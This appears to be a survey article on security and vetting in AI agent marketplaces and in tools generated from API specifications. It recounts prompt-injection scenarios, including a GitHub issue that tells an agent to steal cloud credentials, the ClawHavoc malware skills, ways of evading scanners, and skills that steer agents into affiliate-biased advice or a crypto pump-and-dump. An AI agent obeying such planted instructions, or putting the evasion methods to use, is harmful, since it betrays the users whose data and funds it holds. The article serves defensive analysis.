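# Third-party agent marketplaces and tools generated from API specifications: security and vetting

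## Agent marketplaces, API specifications and the access they grant

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. A tool is a function, such as one that searches a calendar or sends an email. The model receives each tool's name, a text description and a list of parameters. Instead of writing its own tools, an organisation can install extensions from an agent marketplace, a public catalogue where outside publishers list agents, tools and packaged instructions. It can also run a generator that turns an OpenAPI specification into tools. An OpenAPI specification is a machine-readable file that lists the requests a service's API (application programming interface) accepts from other programs.

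Installing a marketplace extension or generating tools from an API specification can expose an agent to outside code, outside text or an entire API, and that agent may already have access to someone's files and logins. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifty papers on the security of such systems, which it defines by five properties: a language model that plans, tools with side effects, a memory, privileged execution on a user's machine or in the cloud, and openness to third-party extensions. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all fit this definition, as does OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and extend from a marketplace called ClawHub.

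### How a call reaches a service

A language model produces only text, so another program must read that text and act on it. Many agents handle this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol from November 2024. The host is the application a person uses, and it manages the model, the conversation and the permissions. Inside the host, a client maintains the connection to one MCP server, a program that offers tools. An MCP server can run as a subprocess on the user's machine or as a remote service, according to AI Engineer.

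Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tools, illustrates the exchange with a weather service. The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool, which here consists of the name `get_weather`, a one-line description, and a schema that requires one string, `location`. The host places the definitions in the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes. When a user asks about New York, the model outputs the tool's name and the argument "New York", which the client sends in a `tools/call` request. The server then runs its own code, which often calls another service's API, and returns a result such as a temperature of 72°F. The host adds the result to the context, and the model selects the next step.

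The server's text enters the model's context twice, as a tool's description before any call and as a result after it. A tool's definition may also carry annotations, such as `readOnlyHint`, which the server uses to declare that a tool changes nothing. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A post on annotations from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

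According to the overview of the Model Context Protocol specification, tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and hosts must obtain the user's consent before invoking one, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this requirement. Whether the user sees a confirmation prompt therefore depends on the host.

### Four things an organisation can add

The access that comes with an extension depends heavily on which kind it is.

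| Addition | Whose code runs, and where | Whose credentials it uses | Outside text the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hosted by its seller | The seller's, on the seller's machines | Those the customer grants to the seller | The seller's standing instructions, and whatever data the agent fetches |
| Skill installed locally | The publisher's scripts, and commands the agent composes from the skill's instructions, on the user's machine or in a sandbox | The user's own, as far as the agent can reach them | The skill's name and description, its instructions, and the output of its scripts |
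| Remote MCP server | The publisher's, on the publisher's machines | A key or token the user authorises, or the publisher's own | Tool names, descriptions and results |
| Tools generated from an OpenAPI specification | The generator's output, usually on the organisation's machines, with the API provider's code behind it | A key or token the organisation configures | Names and descriptions from the specification, and the API's responses |

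Devin, Cognition AI's cloud agent for software engineering, is hosted by its seller. When a customer connects such an agent to a code repository, for example, the seller's software can act there with the authority the customer granted. The customer normally cannot read the agent's code or instructions, so they can examine little in advance besides the seller's documents and the permissions the agent requests.

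A skill is a folder that the user can open and read. Its one required file, SKILL.md, has a short header with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the host copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the context. If the model matches a description to the user's request, the agent reads the full instructions. It opens supplementary files and runs scripts only when the instructions refer to them. Only a script's output, never its source code, reaches the model. In the paper's example, a skill for PDF files instructs the agent to run a bundled program, `extract.py`, after downloading the PDF if it is on the network.

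Those scripts run with the user's own privileges unless the host confines them, so what a skill can access depends partly on the product that runs it. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API and with full local privileges under Claude Code, although Claude Code now offers isolation modes. Authors can list the tools a skill needs in a field named `allowed-tools`. Claude Code applies that field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it.

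A remote MCP server runs on the publisher's machines, so its code cannot read the user's disk directly. However, the publisher receives every argument the model sends and controls everything the server returns. The server's powers in the user's accounts depend on the credential, the key or token that a service accepts as proof of authority. Under the specification, a server may offer only those tools that the caller's credential permits. An MCP server installed on the user's own machine is closer to a skill's script, since it may have the same access to the system as the user.

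Generated tools bring in less of a stranger's code and more of an API. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2026), in *From REST to MCP*, set a piece of GitHub's OpenAPI specification beside the matching tool on GitHub's official MCP server. Without its optional parameters, the piece of the specification comes to five lines:

```yaml
/search/repositories:
  get:
    parameters:
      - {name: q, in: query, required: true,
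         schema: {type: string}}
```

The tool, again without the optional parameters, looks like this in MCP's format:

```json
{
  "name": "search_repositories",
  "description": "Find GitHub repositories by name, description, or topics.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"query": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

GitHub designed the server that provides this tool, and its developers renamed `q` to `query`. A generator does the same kind of translation automatically for every operation in the specification, where an operation is one HTTP method on one path of an API. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, while its own server offers 51 tools. A generator can turn a destructive operation such as `DELETE /customers/{id}` into a tool as easily as a search. Because it usually takes its tool descriptions from the specification, whoever writes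 that file also writes text that the model will read.

### Harm without malicious code

Prompt injection is text in data, instructions or tool descriptions that makes a model follow instructions from someone other than its user. It works because models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email. Database programmers solved a similar problem with parameterised queries, which send the command separately from the user's values so that a value is never run as a command. As Li and colleagues point out, skills have no such separation. The developer's instructions and the data the skill handles are both natural language, and the model processes them in the same way.

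Chen and colleagues describe a possible attack in which a developer asks OpenClaw to summarise recent GitHub issues and update a project's documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the file that holds the developer's Amazon cloud credentials, send its contents to an outside address, and delete the project's version history. The agent runs with the developer's privileges, so every step is an ordinary local action, and the logs show a series of legitimate-looking tool calls. The hidden instructions reach the agent as data, through a tool that works correctly, without anyone installing anything malicious.

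A malicious skill has a more direct path, since people install skills so that an agent will follow what is in them. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found skills on ClawHub that often looked clean but contained instructions for the agent to download and run programs from elsewhere. A scanner that examined only the code inside such a package could find nothing wrong.

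An ordinary software package can do as much damage as a skill once it runs. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares skills and MCP servers with packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and rates all three as having full power to execute code and minimal vetting. It rates autonomy as none for an npm package and high for a skill. A package does what its code specifies when another program calls it. The effect of a skill also depends on how a model interprets its text, what the user asked, and which other tools are available, so a reviewer can read every word of a skill and still not know which commands an agent will compose from it.

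That dependence on other tools limits what anyone can conclude from examining a single listing. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The Model Context Protocol project's post on annotations cites a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar entry, an MCP server for calendars and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The project considers an email search tool neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on the whole session. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, and marketplace reviewers cannot know those combinations in advance.

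### From plugins to skills

ChatGPT's plugins combined a marketplace with API specifications. In 2023 OpenAI began letting outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, connect their services to the chatbot. A developer supplied an OpenAPI specification and a short manifest that pointed to it. The manifest had one description for people and another for the model, so a publisher could give the model text that the user might never see. OpenAI's testers found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection and send fraudulent emails.

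Li and colleagues rank plugins as the most tightly constrained of the mechanisms that have come into wide use. The code ran on the provider's servers, the model could call only the operations in the specification, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. The ranking is based on an analysis of the designs, and the study does not measure how often attacks succeed. Plugins were still vulnerable to prompt injection. Willison (2023) describes a proof of concept by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which a web page fetched through one plugin contained instructions that led to the theft of private data. A review of the plugin would not have found these instructions because they were on the page.

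Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down on 9 April 2024. It directed developers to custom GPTs, which are configurable versions of ChatGPT. Their Actions feature, like plugins, was defined by an OpenAPI file. OpenAI later directed developers to connectors based on MCP.

With MCP, developers no longer had to build a separate integration for each pairing of application and service. MCP had no compulsory review, and people typically installed servers straight from source-code repositories. Like plugins, many MCP servers call the services' web APIs. Mastouri and colleagues examined 116 official MCP servers and found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the vendor's existing REST API, a common type of web API built from HTTP methods and paths. The sample excluded vendors without a documented REST API, so the share among all MCP servers is probably lower.

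Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Writing a skill takes no programming, and large companies also publish them. *@skills* (2026) counted 958 skills from 21 major providers, including 138 from Amazon Web Services and 92 from Google. A provider with a command-line program can reach every agent that has shell access by publishing one skill that explains the program, rather than maintaining an MCP server for each.

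The catalogues grew quickly. In December 2025 Liu and colleagues collected 27,365 listings from the marketplace skills.rest and 15,082 from another, skillsmp. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a January 2026 crawl of skillsmp that found 73,193, though some of the increase may come from differences in how the crawlers searched. *After the Party* (2026) reports that the number of visible skills on ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days during the first half of 2026. It also reports that 61,990 skills had results from all three of the marketplace's security scanners, so ClawHub had at least that many.

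MCP servers have an official registry, and two censuses from August 2026 differ on its size. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers, and Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 24,135. Independent directories can be larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (October 2026) gives 45,340 entries for MCP World, which the Chinese company Baidu runs, and 30,136 for MCP Market. Many registry entries do not work. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those in the registry that install from npm and run locally, and only 48.8% completed the protocol's opening exchange. The registry's records also lack tool definitions, so a buyer cannot use them to read the descriptions that a model will read.

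Anyone who relies on these catalogues needs to know what gets in, and what review catches and when. In February 2026, ClawHub required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least a week old, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), a report on the ClawHavoc malware campaign. The official Model Context Protocol registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, accepts information that publishers report about themselves, and its maintainers remove bad entries after someone flags them (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

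Li and colleagues observe that a user's approval applies to a skill's identity and not to a particular version of its text, so the approval carries over when the publisher rewrites the skill. An MCP server's list of tools may also change over time. Even when every check has worked, a non-malicious skill or a correctly generated tool still acts with whatever privileges and credentials the organisation has given it.

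## What marketplace operators say they check

Marketplace operators publish documents describing who may list a tool or agent and what they inspect. These documents show what an operator has promised, which may differ from what it does. In *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, for example, the maintainers of Model Context Protocol's official registry promise to remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers. Yet more than half of the servers in Afsar's random sample did not complete the opening exchange. Some of these failures may have come from a missing setting, but the result is hard to reconcile with a registry cleared of broken servers. The maintainers themselves warn users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

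Operators' promises about what they check vary across three open catalogues (ClawHub, skills.sh and the official MCP Registry) and Anthropic's more selective directory. OpenAI and the enterprise marketplaces of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Salesforce set their own terms, which can't be inferred from the rules of the catalogues and directory above.

### Open catalogues

The website skills.sh indexes public skills from outside repositories but does not host them. Its *Terms of use* describe no identity check for authors. According to the terms, the site runs automated security scans but cannot guarantee that any skill is safe, and it tells users to read a skill's SKILL.md and source repository before installing it on an important system. The operator provides the site and its installation program "as is" and honours reasonable takedown requests, for instance when an author has removed a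 skill from its source repository.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry checks identity only by requiring publishers to prove that they control their namespace, the part of a server's name that identifies its owner. They can do this through GitHub or by completing a challenge using their domain's DNS records or website. The registry leaves the scanning of server code to the package registries from which servers are installed and the downstream catalogues that copy its entries. Its maintainers will not remove a server because it is buggy or has security vulnerabilities.

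When the registry removes a server, it normally marks the entry as deleted but leaves the information available to other programs. Downstream catalogues may then drop the server, but any that don't act on the change can still offer it, even if the registry removed it as malware.

ClawHub stores the packages it lists, so it can withhold them. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* says anyone can upload if their GitHub account is old enough. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub then checks that the publisher's access token is valid for the chosen owner name, validates the files and metadata, and holds the release as pending while automated checks run. Users cannot find or install the release until it passes. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub does not publish it. ClawHub also rejects skills labelled with topics such as "official", "verified" or "trusted".

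OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits obfuscated installation commands, undeclared requirements for secrets or private keys, and tools that spend money without clear human approval. It also prohibits installers that download a script and run it immediately, unless people can easily review what the installers do. The malicious skills that VirusTotal found often relied on such downloads.

After a listing is published on ClawHub, signed-in users can report it, and moderators can hide it, restore it or ban the publisher. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, and an account that still exceeds the threshold after an automatic warning may lose its standing without a person deciding the case. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* directs people to report vulnerabilities in a third-party skill's own code to its publisher, because ClawHub does not maintain or patch that code.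 A well-meant skill could therefore stay exploitable for as long as its publisher ignores the report.

### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic reviews MCP servers, skills and plugins before it includes them in its directories. Its Software Directory Policy requires developers to supply verified contact information, a test account with sample data and at least three working examples. Software that collects user data or connects to a remote service also needs a privacy policy. Developers must verify that they own or control the API endpoints and domains their software connects to, although plugins may use any connector already approved for the directory.

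Several rules concern the text that the model reads. A tool's description must match what the tool does and must not interfere with Claude's use of other tools. Developers may not include hidden or encoded instructions, or direct Claude to fetch instructions about its behaviour from an external source. Without that last rule, a publisher could change those instructions after Anthropic had approved the listing.

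Anthropic also requires MCP servers to include annotations such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. These are untrusted claims under the protocol, but a reviewer with a test account can compare them with what the tools do. Unless it gives written permission, Anthropic does not admit software that transfers money or other financial assets.

Anthropic's *Connectors directory* labels connectors, which are MCP servers that work with Claude, according to how thoroughly they were reviewed. A Community connector has passed automated checks but has not had an in-depth review. A Verified connector has tools that Anthropic tested and found to meet its policy at the time. The directory page lists security among the things Anthropic reviews in Verified connectors, but Anthropic cautions in a fuller explanation of the labels that verification "isn't a security audit". The Verified label therefore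 doesn't show that anyone examined the server's code.

The label also does not limit what a connector can do with a user's data. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as those of any other connector the user has authorised. With either label, the developer still runs the server and controls its tools after the review.

| | ClawHub | skills.sh | Official MCP Registry | Anthropic's directory |
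|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | GitHub account of a minimum age; right to publish under the owner name | None in its terms | Control of the namespace, through GitHub, DNS or a website | Verified contact information; developer must control connected endpoints |
| Automated scan | Every release, before publication | Yes; its terms do not describe the method | Left to package registries and downstream catalogues | Yes, for Community connectors |
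| Human review | Of reports and flagged cases | None in its terms | Maintainers act on reports, with limited capacity | Closer review for Verified connectors |
| Re-review of updates | Every new version; nightly monitoring of plugins | Not in its terms | Not in its moderation policy | "Ongoing reviews", with no interval stated |
| Permission disclosure | Publishers declare credentials; the audit gives a risk level | Users read the skill themselves | Not in its moderation policy | Accurate descriptions and tool annotations |
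| Removal | Hides, blocks or removes listings; bans publishers | Honours reasonable takedown requests | Marks entries as deleted | At any time, for any reason |
| Guarantees and liability | Audits are no guarantee of safety | No warranty | No guarantee of moderation | No liability to the developer for removal |

The last row mixes different kinds of statement. A warning that an audit guarantees nothing helps users decide how much to rely on the audit. The clause in Anthropic's directory terms protects the company against a developer whose software it removes, but does not settle what a user could claim after an attack.

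### ClawHub's pipeline since February 2026

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, announced the scanning of ClawHub skills after attackers had tried to publish known malware there. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported the arrangement, a partnership with the Google-owned service VirusTotal, in February. As OpenClaw described it, the original process had seven steps:

1. ClawHub packed the skill's files into a ZIP archive with consistent compression and timestamps. It added a file containing the publisher's details and the version history.
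2. It computed the archive's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the archive changes.
3. It looked up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal already had a verdict from its Code Insight tool for that exact archive, ClawHub used it.
4. If there was no such verdict, ClawHub uploaded the archive for a fresh scan.
5. Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, analysed the package, starting with SKILL.md and continuing to any scripts. It looked for downloads of outside code, access to sensitive data, network activity and instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour.
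6. ClawHub acted on one of three verdicts. It approved a benign skill automatically, left a suspicious skill available with a warning, and blocked downloads of a malicious one.
7. It scanned all active skills again every day.

Without consistent packaging, two archives of identical files can have different hashes, for instance if their timestamps differ. But ClawHub included the publisher's details in the archive, so a copy of a known malicious skill uploaded from another account would have a new hash and need a fresh analysis. Software produced the verdict on such a skill, and no person had to approve it. The daily scans could reveal a threat that VirusTotal had learned about since the previous day, but they could not show what a skill would later download from an outside address.

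OpenClaw acknowledged in the announcement that the scan would miss some attacks. A skill that tells an agent in ordinary language to do something harmful does not trigger a virus signature, and a carefully written prompt injection does not appear in a threat database. Code Insight does read such language, but it is itself a language model, so an attacker could try to mislead it in the same way as the agent.

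By June OpenClaw had rebuilt the process around risks that malware scanners were not designed to find. It gave the example of a skill that is described as summarising a user's logs but includes a script that sends them elsewhere. Another skill might be accurately described and still direct the agent to a command-line program that wipes a live system if the agent chooses the wrong option.

Under the new design, ClawHub examined a skill before publishing it. Three scanners sent their findings to ClawScan, a system built on OpenAI's Codex agent. The scanners were ClawHub's own static analysis, which looks for dangerous patterns in code, VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which also looks for hidden instructions. ClawScan assessed their findings together with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and classified the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. A SkillSpector finding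 could not block a skill by itself. OpenClaw used a model for the final judgement partly because the three scanners rarely flagged the same skills.

ClawHub also began attaching a Skill Card to each skill, listing its publisher, capabilities, origin and scan results. OpenClaw says that ClawHub verifies this information rather than taking it from the publisher's description.

In July, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still included VirusTotal in the audit, but only as "telemetry" that did not replace ClawScan's analysis. The current version replaces VirusTotal with A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. A.I.G checks a skill's instructions for patterns associated with vulnerabilities and passes its findings to ClawScan, which gives the verdict. Because A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent supplies a fix.

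Users now see two ratings, an audit status and a risk level. The audit status is advice on what to do, given as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, with separate labels for unfinished or failed audits. The risk level, from low to high, mainly describes how much power a release has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts may receive Review and a medium risk level even though it works exactly as described. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested authority and contents are consistent.

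In a notice on a listing audited in May, ClawHub (2026) said that ClawScan reviews a skill's files and metadata without running the skill. The scan therefore cannot observe how a script would respond to a particular server reply.

How ClawHub checks older listings is less clear than it was in February. OpenClaw's *Publishing* page describes a nightly scan of plugins, which is for monitoring and does not block publication. Neither that page nor the current audit page repeats the earlier promise to scan every active skill daily, though ClawHub may still do so.

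### The case for minimum duties

Most of these rules concern whether a listing should enter a catalogue. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) focuses more on what happens after something goes wrong. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technologist who works on platform governance, imagines a small finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. The extension requests broad access to email and files, which seems reasonable for the job. A week later, a supplier calls because the automation has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can establish which extension ran or what it sent, and the marketplace cannot confirm who published it or whether disabling it will stop it.

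Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace is not ready to distribute such extensions at scale unless it can answer four questions from its own records: what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it was stopped. To make those answers possible, he proposes six duties:

- verify publishers and track changes between versions;
- explain an extension's access in plain language, and give it only the permissions it needs by default;
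- restrict risky actions by default, including rapid repetition of high-risk changes;
- give users a readable history of what ran and what it changed;
- disable an extension or one of its permissions quickly, so that it actually stops;
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify the people affected.

He also wants marketplaces to publish the percentage of extensions with verified publishers and clear access disclosures, and how long it typically takes to disable an extension and to remove a malicious one. Since operators could game these figures, independent reviewers should be able to check a sample against logs and version histories.

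The four operators come closest to meeting the duties that apply before installation. ClawHub and the MCP Registry check that a publisher controls an account or namespace, although this may reveal little about the person behind it. ClawHub's audit and Anthropic's rules on descriptions give users some information about what a tool can do. Anthropic requires connectors in fields such as finance and medicine to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible action, and ClawHub bans tools that spend money without human approval.

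None of the rules above would let a marketplace answer Bouzoukas's question about what ran. ClawHub records versions and downloads. Its command-line program may also report installations when the user is logged in, but users can turn this off, and ClawHub uses the reports for aggregate counts. Those counts don't show whether an agent used a skill on a given day or which files it opened. A skill's declared credentials show only what it requested, since its actual access depended on the user's machine and settings at the time.

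ClawHub can block new downloads of a skill, but an installed skill is a folder in the user's workspace, and ClawHub's published rules describe no way to disable that copy. The rules provide for emailing the publisher when a scanner flags a release as malicious, but include no similar promise to notify everyone who installed it. Anthropic can remove a connector from its directory, and users can revoke Claude's access through the connected service's own settings. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy sets no deadline for removing abusive software and does not commit to notifying the software's users.

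One objection to Bouzoukas's proposal is that it assigns these records to a body that may never see the events. A skill runs inside an agent on someone's computer, and skills.sh does not host the files. An open catalogue would know what each skill did only if the agent reported its activity, which would create a privacy problem. The host application is better placed to keep the history because it passes every tool call to the right server. Anthropic operates both a directory and the Claude applications that use it, so it could keep these records more easily than skills.sh could. Independent catalogues would probably have to share the duty with the makers of agents.

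Admission decisions are easier for outsiders to inspect. OpenClaw has released the scan results for 67,453 skill versions as a public dataset, so researchers can examine ClawHub's verdicts instead of relying only on the operator's description of its own process. The dataset does not include the figures Bouzoukas asks for on how long it takes to disable an extension.

Bouzoukas suggests that governments regulate the distribution of extensions rather than the models. Consumer protection authorities could require access disclosures, activity records and notices after a removal, which the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce in the United States. Public bodies could demand the same records in their contracts without a new law. He acknowledges that minimum standards could protect large incumbents if compliance required a proprietary certificate, but he considers the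 six duties simple enough for small marketplaces to meet.

These are proposals, and it is unclear whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act or Digital Services Act already places duties on catalogues of this kind. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, much may depend on whether an operator counts as a distributor of the software or only as its host. The four operators differ on this point, since ClawHub stores and serves the packages, while skills.sh links to other people's repositories.

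## Reported attacks through agent marketplaces

In late January 2026, when anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, attackers began uploading skills that led people to install malware. Most of what outsiders know about this campaign and later ones comes from security firms. A case report can establish that an attack happened and how it worked, but not how common such attacks are, because investigators choose where to look and publish what they find. Most of these firms also sell protection against the threats they describe. Koi (2026), for example, exposed the January campaign in a report that also introduced the company's tool for checking skills against its own database.

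### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent he had set up audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, and Yomtov validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of them, which used nearly identical tactics, to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as software people were likely to search for, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 imitations of ClawHub's own command-line program, with names such as `clawhubb` and `cllawhub`.

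Other investigators soon published different totals. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports 386 malicious skills from seven accounts. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, reports 1,184 packages from twelve accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067 of the packages.

| Source and date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
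| OpenSourceMalware, 3 February | 386 | Skills published by seven suspect accounts |
| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history, including those it had removed |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Malicious skills found as the marketplace grew to more than 10,700 |

Antiy's total is larger mainly because Antiy searched the upload history, while Koi's first audit covered the skills available at one time. Antiy also included skills that Koi kept separate from ClawHavoc because they used other techniques. OpenSourceMalware counted by account, and it marked a few of those accounts' skills as harmless in its own analysis.

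These totals don't show how many separate attacks there were. For example, one account published 28 copies of the same fake updater under slightly different names. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 by the 3,498 skills on ClawHub when Antiy published also doesn't give an infection rate, because the marketplace had already removed most of the malicious skills.

The Mac version of the malware was an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and files and sends them to an attacker. Koi and Antiy identified it as Atomic macOS Stealer, although OpenSourceMalware thought its sample was probably a new strain of another family, NovaStealer. According to Koi, Atomic can take saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, SSH keys (which log a developer into other machines), documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows, the skills delivered a trojan that could also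 record keystrokes. These findings come from analysis of the malware, so they don't show what any particular victim lost.

Publishing cost the attackers almost nothing. Li and colleagues point out that each attempt required only a SKILL.md file, an account of the minimum age and time to prepare the package. The preparation may have been quick, since Antiy suspects that the attackers used AI to write the 500 to 700 lines of documentation that made a skill look professional. The malware was probably the larger expense. According to Koi, criminals rent the Atomic malware on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month.

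### One skill from listing to theft

Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill named `clawhub`, which posed as the official program for managing skills. Someone could have stopped the attack at several points before it reached a victim's passwords. The last two steps below draw on Koi's and Antiy's analyses of Mac malware from the same campaign.

1. **The attacker publishes the skill.** An account called zaycv uploaded `clawhub` with a description that promised better performance. ClawHub, as the operator, could have refused to let an unknown publisher use the marketplace's own name.
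2. **Someone installs it.** ClawHub's counter reached 7,743 downloads. A user who checked the publisher would have found an account with no history offering what looked like an essential official tool.
3. **The instructions ask for another program.** SKILL.md said that the skill needed a separate download. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which automated scanners could not open. Mac users got a link to a code-sharing site with a command to copy. The package itself contained no malware, but an operator that read its instructions could have caught the request.
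4. **The user or the agent runs the command.** The user could have declined. An agent with access to the command line could have refused too, or its host could have demanded approval. Those controls do nothing if the user pastes the command into a terminal, outside the agent.
5. **The malware arrives.** The command printed a reassuring message while it fetched a script from the attacker's server. In the chain that Koi traced, the script then downloaded the infostealer and stripped a marker that prompts macOS to check unfamiliar programs.
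6. **The malware collects and sends the data.** It displayed a fake system prompt asking for the user's password, then packed what it found into an archive and sent it out. A user who refused to give the password might have limited the damage.

ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February, but the attacker could publish again for free. Later that day, Snyk found that the attacker had published a renamed version, `clawdhub1`, which had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning.

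A few of the skills outside the main campaign gave users much less warning because their attacks did not depend on asking them to do anything suspicious. Koi found two tools for searching Polymarket, a prediction market, that worked as advertised. But an ordinary search also ran a command, hidden around line 180 of the code, that gave the attacker live control of the computer. A weather tool called `rankaj` read OpenClaw's configuration file, which could hold keys for paid AI services, and sent the contents to an outside address. To stop these attacks, someone would have had to inspect the code or confine the skills so that they could not read that file or contact an unknown server.

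ClawHub initially relied on people to report malicious skills. OpenClaw's founder then added a rule that hid any skill reported by three different users. Antiy considered the rule necessary but far from sufficient. On 5 February, it found that 60 malicious packages from one account were still accessible and had been downloaded 14,285 times in total.

### Malicious skills after scanning began

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the marketplace had started scanning skills with VirusTotal and later ClawScan. The group found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

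Two of the five skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service for investors. They repeated the ClawHavoc method almost exactly, with a required first step that led to a page of commands and then to a Mac infostealer, but the attackers had changed the malware and the server behind it. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the skills and returned no verdict on the other, even though more than 300 skills in the original campaign had used the same structure.

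A skill called `omnicogg` put a malicious command at the start of its README file and followed it with 22 MB of filler to avoid detection. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict on this one. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly disclosed the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

Unit 42's five cases show that malicious skills got through, including by methods that were already well known. The scanners' failure rate cannbe calculated from these cases, because Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined or how many ClawHub blocked. Unit 42 also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its article lists Koi's software among Palo Alto Networks' products.

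Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes another skill that passed ClawHub's checks. It posed as a tool for recovering the state of a distributed system. Its script fetched data from a server, decoded it in an order the server specified, and loaded the result with a Python feature that can execute code hidden in the data. Each operation has legitimate uses, but together they let whoever controlled the server run any code on the user's computer.

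The server was already offline, so Tencent built a substitute to demonstrate the attack. Its account contains no evidence that the skill harmed anyone. The script was called `poc.py`, and "poc" commonly stands for "proof of concept", so it may have been a researcher's test. Tencent found it with its A.I.G scanner, which it promotes in the same article.

### Financial abuse through instructions

The publishers of the other two skills in Unit 42's report stood to profit from what the agent recommended or did with a user's money, without needing to infect a computer.

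One of them, `money-radar`, offered advice on brokers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Every time the agent used the skill, it first had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product came with an affiliate link, which earns a commission for whoever supplies it, and the instructions in SKILL.md were to always use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time, which would change the advice given by every agent with the skill.

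Affiliate links are common on comparison websites and are not necessarily abusive, but here the user asked an agent for financial advice, and the agent presented a choice limited by someone else's commissions as its own expertise. A malware scanner would find little in such a skill. A reviewer would have to judge whether the advice was honest, and even a careful review of the product list would be out of date once the publisher changed the list. Approval prompts would not help much either, because an agent can give bad advice without taking any action that needs approval.

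The instructions in the `letssendit` skill led agents to send cryptocurrency to a wallet that the operator controlled, as part of a group launch of a new token. The token's price rose as people bought it. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy first, at the lowest price, and then allocate tokens to the agents. The token would then go on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated purchases for real demand. The operator could sell to these buyers and leave them with the losses.

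Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme but does not report how many agents took part or how much anyone lost. A host could have interrupted the scheme more easily than the biased advice, by requiring a person to approve each transfer.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported a campaign on skills.sh in which the skills were harmless at first. According to Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its real skills, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copied skills had begun collecting installations on skills.sh by 5 July, when their text was still identical to the originals.

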